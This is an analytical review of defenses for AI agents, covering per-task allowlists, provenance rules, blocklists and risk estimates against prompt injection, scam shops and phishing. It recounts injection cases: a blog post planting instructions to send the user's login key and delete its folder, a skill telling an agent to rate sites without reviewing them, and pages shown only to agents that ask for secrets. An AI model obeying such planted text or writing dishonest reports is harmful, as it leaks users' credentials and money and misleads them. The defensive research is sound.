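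The approval records work as an allowlist in which each entry permits one use. Network operators already keep such records for other reasons, but someone who asks an agent to sort out their email has nothing comparable.

### A list for each task

For users without such records, a model can write a list from the request itself. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this before the agent reads any outside material, so planted text can't influence the list. The user can edit the list before the task begins. A fixed list of prohibitions also always applies, and anything on neither list triggers a request for approval.

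In their example, a user asks the agent to summarize three recent blog posts from a page on pastebin.com and save the summary in a reports folder. ClawGuard produces these rules:

| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The pastebin.com page | Hidden `.onion` sites and others |
| Files | The reports folder | The folder that holds the user's login keys, and others |
| Tools | Fetch a page, read a file, write a file | Run a command |

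The agent fetches the posts, which the list permits. The third post contains planted instructions to send the user's private login key to an outside server and then delete the key folder. The agent tries to run a command that would send the key, and ClawGuard refuses it because the task's list forbids commands and the fixed rules separately forbid access to the key folder. The agent then saves its summary in the reports folder, as the list permits.

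Nothing goes wrong for the user in this example, but a small change would produce a wrongful refusal. Suppose the second post contains only a link to the full text on the writer's own site. The request didn't mention that site, so it isn't on the list. ClawGuard would ask the user, and if nobody answered in time, it would refuse a harmless fetch that the summary needs. Writing the list early protects it from the attacker, but also means it can't reflect what the agent legitimately learns along the way.

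Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on six sets of attacks. In the three sets that placed hostile text in web pages and other outside content, every unprotected model resisted at least 92.8 percent of attacks, so the list could stop few more. ClawGuard made more difference when the attack was in a tool's description or in a "skill", a downloaded instruction file that gives an agent new abilities. The average share of attacks that failed rose from 57 to 87 percent in the skill tests, and from 62 to 90 percent and 76 to 94 percent in the two sets of tool attacks. Some of this improvement may not come from the lists, because ClawGuard also has a model inspect each skill before its first use.

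Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-5.4 required no forbidden action. One skill for reviewing websites contained an instruction to give sustainable-energy sites a high score without reviewing them. An agent that follows this instruction writes a dishonest report using only permitted tools.

To measure how much ClawGuard interfered with ordinary work, the researchers tested agents on web, operating-system and coding tasks. If the user rejected every approval request, agents completed 87.4 percent as much work as without ClawGuard. If the user could approve up to three requests per task, they completed 95.1 percent as much. The reduction was largest on web tasks, where agents completed 78.5 percent as much without approvals and 91.7 percent as much with them.

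No user in these tests achieved both the higher completion rate and the reported safety. The safety tests assumed a user who rejects every request, which corresponds to the 87.4 percent figure. A user who approves requests to get more work done might also approve an attack, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

### Rules about where data came from

A list of permitted tools can't stop an agent from misusing a tool that its task requires. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a summary of a supplier's document, and the document contains instructions to send private company files to an outsider. The agent needs the email tool to send the summary, so the tool must be on the list.

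*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records what each action depends on. It marks the supplier's document as untrusted and the company files as sensitive. Anything that depends on a marked item, directly or indirectly, receives the same mark. One rule then forbids sending an outsider any email that carries both marks. An email based only on the supplier's document carries one mark, so the rule allows it.

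A model's output may depend on anything it has read, so FORGE assumes that every message the model writes depends on the whole conversation so far. Once the agent reads one untrusted page, FORGE marks everything the agent does afterward as untrusted. A strict rule against important actions in that state would stop much legitimate work, so Palumbo and colleagues also wrote provenance rules. For each action, these check whether the user asked for its effect and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source.

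They compared both approaches with an allowlist of tools that a model wrote for each task from the user's request. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model. Each of the five rounds included AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks and 949 runs with attacks. In every version below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which helps the model stay on task.

| Rules | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
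|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Per-task tool allowlist | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Strict rule after untrusted text | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| Provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The strict rule seems a poor choice here, because the provenance rules were about as safe and allowed nearly twice as much work. The choice between the provenance rules and the tool allowlist is harder. About 29 of the 949 attacks took effect under the allowlist, compared with about two under the provenance rules. But when nobody was attacking, agents completed 11 fewer tasks in every hundred with the provenance rules than with the allowlist. That trade-off might be worthwhile for an agent that makes payments but not for one that drafts documents.

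*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that turns an organization's written policy into rules, and compares it with Progent, in which a model writes permissions for each task. The comparison used AgentDojo's banking tasks and the same agent model for both systems. Attacks succeeded in 46.5 percent of runs without protection, 5.6 percent with Progent and none with NOMOS.

Twelve of Progent's 16 failures came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but did not give the account number. The permissions came from the request, so they could not specify the account, and they allowed payments to the attacker's account. NOMOS permitted payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. This rule stopped the attacker, but in one of these tasks the genuine account number appeared only in the bill, so NOMOS refused the real payment too.

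None of these tests compares fixed, per-task and provenance rules directly, and their results can't be reliably ranked against each other because the models and tasks differ. A fixed list makes sense if the agent never needs the dangerous tool. If the agent's needs vary, per-task lists let it complete more work. Provenance rules can also prevent misuse of a tool the agent needs, but they refuse more work.

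Rules can help an agent complete more tasks when success requires obeying a policy. Palumbo and colleagues tested three models on simulated airline customer service with a system called FORGE, which blocked forbidden actions and returned the reason. The success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent because agents often corrected themselves after being blocked.

### When the model writes a bad rule

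Models make mistakes when they write rules, and software then enforces the mistakes exactly. Yu and colleagues had a model extract 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy and 53 from a retailer's. Simple automatic checks found structural faults in 29 of the airline rules and 7 of the retail rules. In one case, the policy required agents to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model's rule blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have proceeded.

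Other rules run but enforce the wrong policy. A telephone company required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying records of tasks that agents had completed without rules. The new rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those records. A developer could test any list this way before using it, although the test wouldn't cover situations missing from the records.

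Some errors make a rule too permissive. In the Slack tasks, one rule checked for a detail that the tool didn't use, so it never blocked anything, and attackers' actions went through in 15 of 105 runs. Automatic repair reduced the number of successful attacks to zero but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. The permissive version would therefore have scored better in a test that used only ordinary tasks.

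A stronger model may write better lists, but the evidence is indirect. With ClawGuard and no approvals, agents using GPT-5.4 lost 8.1 percent of their completed work, compared with 21.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhao and colleagues think the stronger models wrote more precise rules. In each case, the same model wrote the rules and ran the agent, so a model that is easy to fool may also write a poor list. NOMOS's checks also found faults in rules written by a leading model.

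### Known attacks and simulated services

The agents in these tests mostly worked with simulated accounts and tools, and Shayoni and colleagues scored only one action per scenario. Real services change their pages and addresses, which would probably cause more wrongful refusals. Long tasks also give an attacker more chances.

Most of the attacks were also standard ones, not adapted to the rules under test. An attacker who knows the rules can aim for something they permit. In eight of 288 runs in the NOMOS banking test, the agent redirected an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rules allowed. The attacker didn't benefit, but would have if they had once been a genuine payee.

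Most of the researchers tested systems they had built, and their choice of tasks and settings can favor their own work. Progent's results, for example, were weaker when another group tested it. Its developers reported that automatically written permissions reduced successful attacks to 1.0 percent and lowered task completion by three percentage points. Yu and colleagues, using a different model and only the banking tasks, reported 5.6 percent and a drop of nearly 17 points. They also had a competing system to promote, so neither pair of figures is a neutral estimate.

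The benefit of a list also depends on how often the model would have obeyed the attacker without it. The small models in *NetInjectBench* took an unsafe action in most attacks, while the newer models in the ClawGuard tests ignored nearly all the hostile text in web pages. A list would prevent fewer incidents with models like the newer ones, though it could still stop the attacks they fail to ignore.

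### Agents on scam sites

A fraudulent shop can harm a user without planting instructions for the agent, because the user has already asked the agent to buy something. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and 53 legitimate ones on their own machines, then sent agents with no protective list to shop, book or sign up there. The agents took the harmful final step in 11 percent of the scam tasks with the best of six models, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in 35 percent with the worst, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

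The agents went ahead with 28 percent of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2 percent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Browser blocklists have a similar weakness. In tests by Kaur and colleagues, Chrome caught a much larger share of sites that stole login details than of other scams. A fake shop is therefore more likely than a fake login page to get past both the blocklist and the agent.

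In 220 of 492 failures, the agent mentioned a specific risk before going ahead, and many agents treated the user's request as permission to accept whatever the site demanded. Adding a one-sentence warning that some sites may be scams to the request reduced the share of successful scams by 24 percentage points in the three models tested, and reduced completed tasks on legitimate sites by three points. These results may be optimistic, because the researchers made sure that every scam site showed a sign of fraud before the final step, and they had to add one to about half of the sites.

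The low figure for passwords probably understates the risk. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a link and asked them to log in. Most of the fake pages differed from the real ones only in details such as a misspelled address. Seven models gave away private information in 20 to 77 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna, tested in both studies, failed on 6 percent of *ScamWorld*'s password scams and 50 percent of *CredLeakBench*'s.

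The contrast suggests that agents judge a page mainly by its contents. *ScamWorld* supports this, since hiding the web address from agents made little difference to how often scams succeeded. A list that checks addresses could therefore catch phishing that agents would miss.

Ahmed and colleagues tried a simple version: they put each service's official domain in the prompt and told the agent to compare it with the page's address. GPT-5-mini's failure rate fell from 71.9 to 22.4 percent, and it completed more of the genuine logins. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. Software that releases a password only to the service's official domain would enforce the same rule without relying on the model.

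Agents that checked the address often looked only at the host name and accepted the right name on an unencrypted connection, which someone on the network could read or alter. Claude Opus 4.8 gave away information in 90.6 percent of the cases with an unencrypted connection, compared with 9.4 percent of those with a misspelled domain. A list that uses only the host name as its matching key would allow the same unencrypted connections, so its entries should also require encryption.

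Stopping an agent from logging in to a fake site doesn't complete the user's task. In 672 cases, a phishing message concerned a real task and the agent had the information it needed to find the genuine site. Agents logged in safely at the genuine site in 0 to 28 percent of these cases, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 never disclosed any information, but it also never reached the genuine site.

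### Pages that only agents see

A website that can tell agents from people can show an agent a different page from the one its user would see. *FP-Agent* recorded seven browsing agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum on a specially built site. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from people and from one another, and a classifier trained on these differences detected all seven. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The classifier was trained and tested on the same tasks and site, so it might do worse elsewhere, but a criminal could still target the agents it did recognize.

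For *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a small internal site that showed people ordinary technical documentation but showed agents a false login step requesting a secret stored on the user's computer. The attack worked with all three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This proves that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed now, because the test covered only one site and three models from 2025. Nobody has measured how common such pages are on the open web.

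These pages would be harder to blocklist than ordinary phishing sites. A phishing site that hides from crawlers still has to show its false login page to people, and some of them report it. A site that targets agents can show a harmless page to both crawlers and people, so a user who suspects the site and opens it finds nothing wrong, and neither does a blocklist operator who checks a report.

Operators could use crawlers that imitate agents, and Zychlinski suggests decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site tries to obtain secrets. Agents behave differently, so a crawler that imitates one could miss a page meant for another. Agent makers are better placed because their software receives the harmful page and could attach a copy to a report. Such evidence helped greatly with cloaked phishing sites in *PhishTime*, but copies of what an agent reads may also contain the user's private information.

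An allowlist would still block such a page unless the attacker could put it on a permitted site. An operator who checked that site with an ordinary crawler might then see nothing wrong.

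## Calculating what a list prevents for a person and for an agent

Nobody appears to have measured how much harm a blocklist prevents for agents in everyday use. A simple model can give a rough estimate and show which unknowns matter most, but its results are inferred rather than measured because the inputs come from studies of different sites, years and users.

A blocklist prevents harm only if it contains the harmful page, contains it before the visit, and nobody overrides the block:

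```
share of harm prevented = coverage
                          × share of visits made after listing
                          × share of blocks not overridden
```

Coverage here is the share of harmful visits that go to pages the list contains at some point while they are harmful. The second term is the share of those visits that happen after the entry has reached the user's browser or agent. Suppose 100 people follow links to phishing pages. The operator eventually lists the pages that 70 of them visit, 30 of those 70 arrive after the entry has reached their browsers, and 24 of the 30 heed the warning. The list has then protected 24 of the 100 people.

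### An estimate for people

For phishing sites that imitate banks and card companies, researchers have measured something close to each term in the calculation. Kaur and colleagues found that Chrome showed warnings for 69.8 percent of these sites within a week. In the PayPal records that Oest and colleagues analyzed, about 37 percent of victims arrived after detection. In 2013, Chrome's users heeded 82 percent of its phishing warnings. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 0.70 × 0.37 × 0.82 = 0.21, so the list would prevent about a fifth of the harm.

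None of the three figures fits the formula exactly. Kaur and colleagues counted sites, not visits, and they reported every site to Google, which probably raised the coverage. The figure for warnings is 13 years old. The timing figure overstates protection because browser warnings took about seven hours after detection to reach their full effect, so fewer than 37 percent of the victims could have had full protection. It also understates the share of attempts that came after detection, because Oest and colleagues could count only people who reached the phishing page, not those who turned back at a warning. If warnings turned back half of those who tried to visit after detection, about 54 percent of all attempts came after detection, and the estimate rises from 21 to 31 percent.

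Timing limits the result more than the other terms do. Even if the list eventually contained every page and everyone obeyed it, it would prevent only 37 percent of the harm. If coverage rose to 93 percent, which Google achieved with the simplest planted sites, the list would prevent 28 percent.

For other scams, coverage is the larger problem. Within a week, Chrome showed warnings for 26.7 percent of the online purchase scams in the same study and 12.0 percent of the home improvement scams. With the other two terms unchanged, the list would prevent about 8 percent of the harm from online purchase scams and 4 percent from home improvement scams. These results are less reliable because the timing figure comes from PayPal phishing, and fake shops may attract victims at a different pace.

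### Terms that depend on one another

The formula is exact only if each term counts just the visits that remain after the previous one. Averages from separate studies don't meet this condition, so multiplying them can give the wrong answer.

Blocklists tend to be slower to list the kinds of sites they cover worst. Chrome took a median of 30 hours to warn about the bank impersonations but 142 hours for the home improvement scams, which it also covered worst. Lee and colleagues found that Google was also much less likely to list phishing addresses that used redirection, and took longer to list those it did.

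Suppose harmful visits are split equally between two kinds of page. The list covers 70 percent of visits to the first kind, and 60 percent of those covered visits happen after the page is listed. For the second kind, the figures are 20 and 10 percent. Before any overrides, the list stops 42 percent of visits to the first kind and 2 percent of visits to the second, or 22 percent overall. Multiplying the average of the two coverage figures (45 percent) by the average of the two timing figures (35 percent) gives only 16 percent.

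Overrides also depend on coverage, because people may stop believing the warnings if an operator raises coverage by listing doubtful pages. If coverage rose from 70 to 80 percent while the share of warnings people heeded fell from 82 to 70 percent, the list would prevent no more harm.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from the estimate for people and changes one term in each row.

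| Case | Coverage | Visits after listing | Blocks not overridden | Harm prevented | Basis of the changed figure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Person, bank phishing | 70% | 37% | 82% | 21% | All measured, in separate studies |
| Agent that opens links as mail arrives | 70% | 10% | 82% | 6% | Assumed |
| Agent that mostly finds older pages | 70% | 60% | 82% | 34% | Assumed |
| Block that nobody can override | 70% | 37% | 100% | 26% | A choice of settings |
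| Tired user who can override | 70% | 37% | 5% | 1% | Measured for dangerous commands |

An agent that handles email as it arrives would open many phishing links within minutes, before they could appear on any list. People are slower. Oest and colleagues found that a day after detection, visits to the phishing pages were again growing faster than the number of emails sent, apparently because people were still opening old messages. A blocklist helps these late visitors most, and an agent that keeps up with its inbox would not be one of them.

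Other agents might reach harmful pages later than people do. A research agent that relies on search results may mostly see pages that have been online for weeks. But a search can also lead straight to a new scam. Wu and colleagues describe a fake ALDI shop that bought the top sponsored place in Google's results in 2026. No published data show when agents typically reach harmful pages, so the 10 and 60 percent in the table are guesses.

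Agents also act quickly once they reach a site. Someone who distrusts a shop may wait a day before paying, and the shop may appear on a list in the meantime. When a site deceived the agents that Wu and colleagues tested, the median agent took two actions between the first clear sign of fraud and the payment or other harmful step. A developer could make the agent wait when a task isn't urgent. Chrome warned about 44 percent of the bank impersonations as soon as the researchers found them and about 70 percent a week later, so an agent that waited would have avoided some of them.

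Removing the override raises the estimate by only five percentage points, because people already heed most phishing warnings. Leaving the decision to a tired user could make the list almost useless. The 5 percent in the table is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused after 50 or more approval requests. This is pessimistic for a blocklist, because a warning that names a known scam site is easier to judge than a command among dozens of routine ones.

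The override rate may also change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's changes and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Among reviewers whose rate moved by at least five points, 65 percent became more lenient and 35 percent became stricter. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when short of time.

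Clearer approval requests might help, because some are hard for even an alert user to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever is in that script to run.

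An allowlist has no detection lag, so its timing term is 100 percent. If an allowlist excluded 99 percent of harmful pages and nobody could override it, it would prevent 99 percent of the harm. If every refusal instead became an override request to the same tired user, the allowlist would prevent about 5 percent. Neither calculation includes the harm from an agent reaching a forbidden result through a route the list does not cover.

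### Repeated exposure

If each visit has the same small chance *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful visit in *n* visits is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent may make far more visits than a person, so it can face a high total risk even if each of its visits is no more dangerous than a person's.

The table assumes that one visit in 100,000 leads to a harmful page, as in the earlier example of wrong blocks. It also assumes that a person opens 100 pages a day and an agent 1,000.

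| Over one year | Person | Agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visits | 36,500 | 365,000 |
| Expected harmful visits, no list | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| At least one, no list | 31% | 97% |
| At least one, list that prevents 21% | 25% | 94% |
| At least one, list that prevents 90% | 4% | 31% |

A list that stops a fifth of harmful visits barely changes the agent's chance of making at least one. It still reduces the expected number of harmful visits from 3.7 to 2.9, and the expected number is a better measure if each visit does separate damage. The chance of at least one matters more if a single leak would be ruinous. The agent's list would have to prevent 90 percent of harmful visits to bring its risk down to that of a person with no list.

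The figure of 1,000 pages a day is plausible for a busy agent. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) gave two research agents 18 tasks each. Their searches returned an average of 99 and 105 source records per task, so ten tasks would produce about 1,000. However, an agent may not open every page in its records, and the same page can appear in several of them. In *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), one browsing agent spent a median of 26.6 seconds on a page, compared with 6.8 seconds for people. At the agent's speed, opening 1,000 pages would take about seven and a half hours.

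The one-in-100,000 chance is invented, and the true figure must vary a lot between, say, an agent that reads official documentation and one that follows advertisements. Harmful visits probably also cluster. If a few users' agents make most of them, everyone else has a lower chance of at least one harmful visit.

Reaching a harmful page doesn't always cause harm, either. Wu and colleagues found that scams succeeded 11 to 35 percent of the time. At those rates, 3.7 harmful visits a year would lead to 0.4 to 1.3 completed scams. That estimate is probably too high for most agents, because the test agents were instructed to buy something or sign up on the scam site, while most pages an agent reads require no action.

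### Many copies of one model

If a thousand people open the same scam page, some will probably notice and report it, but a thousand copies of one model are more likely to make the same decision. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes the theoretical concern that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated and the institutions lose the benefit of having many decision-makers.

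*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the errors that AI agents made on 50 forecasting questions and found a correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model and 0.396 between different models. *N* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. Ten copies of one model are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4, independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2.

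Correlation between the mistakes of a model's copies doesn't change the average harm. If the model falls for a fifth of scam pages and a thousand copies visit each page, scams succeed in an average of 200 visits per page. But with perfect correlation, a fifth of the pages deceive all thousand copies and the rest deceive none. A criminal could also raise the average by trying several versions of a page on the model and publishing only one that works.

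Blocklists could also become less effective, because operators depend partly on reports from visitors. Suppose each visitor has a 10 percent chance of recognizing and reporting a scam. With ten independent visitors, the chance of at least one report is 65 percent. If ten copies of a model count as only 1.4 independent visitors, the chance is roughly 14 percent. Scams would then take longer to reach the list as agents replaced people, and people who rely on the same list would also lose protection.

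This estimate applies a correlation from forecasting questions to scam pages, which may be quite different. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) also warns that how much agreement counts as excess depends on how much one would expect from independent models. Models tend to get questions that are hard for everybody wrong together, even if they share no particular flaw, and a very convincing scam might deceive people and models alike.

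Using several models might produce earlier reports. In 105 tasks, Wu and colleagues found that different models named the same main concern about a scam site but disagreed about whether to go ahead. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how often copies of one model would disagree. An advantage of identical copies is that one correction to the model can protect all of them at once.

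### Wrong refusals over a long task

A low rate of wrong refusals can still interrupt many long tasks. If a task needs 20 sites and the list wrongly refuses each of them 1 percent of the time, the chance that all 20 open is 0.99^20, or 82 percent. With 100 sites it falls to 37 percent.

The 1 percent is an assumption, but several studies have measured related rates:

| Source of the refusals | Refusal rate | 20-site task runs unhindered |
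|---|---:|---:|
| ReDence, new websites in October 2026 | 0.002% | over 99.9% |
| Assumed list | 1% | 82% |
| ReDence, legitimate test sites | 3.1% | 53% |
| Websites that turned agents away | 3.5% | 49% |
| Worst of six models asked to spot scams | 9% | 15% |

Kaur and colleagues used an AI system called ReDence to investigate new websites. It wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 legitimate sites in a test, but at most 12 of about 549,000 when they used it on newly certified domains. The test sites were probably harder to classify than the average new site. An earlier version tended to misjudge young businesses with sparse pages, recently registered domains and few reviews. An agent that often deals with such businesses would encounter wrong refusals at a rate far above the average.

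The 9 percent comes from a separate test in which Wu and colleagues asked models directly whether a site was a scam. One model identified essentially all the scams but misclassified 9 percent of the legitimate sites as fraudulent. The 3.5 percent comes from *Beyond the Landing Page* and is how often websites themselves refused agents, which a user's own list can't prevent. The same sites refused people almost as often, 3.0 percent of the time.

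Whether a retry helps depends on why the request was refused. If the cause was a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, a second attempt also has a 99 percent chance of success. Both attempts then fail only 1 time in 10,000, and the 20-site task succeeds 99.8 percent of the time. If the site is wrongly on a blocklist or missing from an allowlist, every retry fails and the task's success rate stays at 82 percent.

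A substitute site can help in either case. If every site had one equally good substitute with its own 1 percent chance of being blocked, the task could finish 99.8 percent of the time. If only half the sites had substitutes, the figure would be about 90 percent. It would also be about 90 percent if every site had a substitute but the list blocked the substitute in half the cases where it blocked the original. A site and its substitute could be blocked together if both were small shops on the same website builder and the list blocked the builder's whole domain.

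Refusals may also cluster within tasks. If one bad entry caused all the failures, it might stop 1 percent of tasks completely and not affect the other 99 percent. The average refusal rate per site would be the same as before, but far fewer users would notice a problem.

### Whether agents' tasks are narrow enough for an allowlist

Some people argue that allowlists work better for agents than for people. A person's browsing is varied and hard to predict, but an agent usually has one task, and someone can specify what the task needs before it starts. A short allowlist can then keep out more harmful pages without blocking much that the agent needs.

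The argument depends more on the task than on who carries it out. An employee who uses only a payroll site all day could work under a short allowlist, while a personal agent that shops, books travel and answers email needs nearly as much of the web as its user does. Agents do have one practical advantage, because software can load a new list for each task, while a person would hardly put up with changing lists many times a day.

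A software build, in which a computer downloads a program's components and assembles them, fits the argument well. The project's files usually name the components, and most come from a few package registries. A developer can run the build once, record every address it contacts and turn the record into an allowlist. If the list omits an address, the build fails until somebody adds it. Later builds can use the new entry, so omissions mainly disrupt the first build that uses the list.

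Fixing a bug is less predictable, because the agent may need to read a forum post or the manual for an unfamiliar tool. The very broad command permissions among Claude Code's users suggest that many developers don't write narrow lists even when the work would allow them. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so its software development no longer depended on handwritten command allowlists.

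The argument doesn't fit open-ended research well. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 203 research tasks on subjects such as competing companies, government policy and everyday facts. Some require the agent to compare sources and resolve conflicts between them. The agent can't know which sources conflict until it has read them, so neither it nor the user could write a complete list beforehand.

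Research agents also cite many sources. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, two agents wrote 18 reports each, with an average of 17 citations per report for one agent and 53 for the other, although some citations may have pointed to the same page. If an allowlist included each useful site with a probability of 95 percent, a report that needed 17 different sites would have all of them only 42 percent of the time. The next question would need other sites, so adding the missing entries would help much less than it does with a build.

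A list can be useful for some research tasks. If a user wants only official statistics, for example, a developer could permit domains that only governments can register. But the list has to apply to the tool that supplies the agent's information. One of the two research agents could open web pages but never did. It worked entirely from what its search service returned, so an allowlist on its page-fetching tool would have checked nothing.

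A research agent can often find a substitute for a refused site, while a build usually can't replace a missing component. But a failed build is obvious, whereas the agent may deliver a report that looks complete but omits a fact found only on the refused site.
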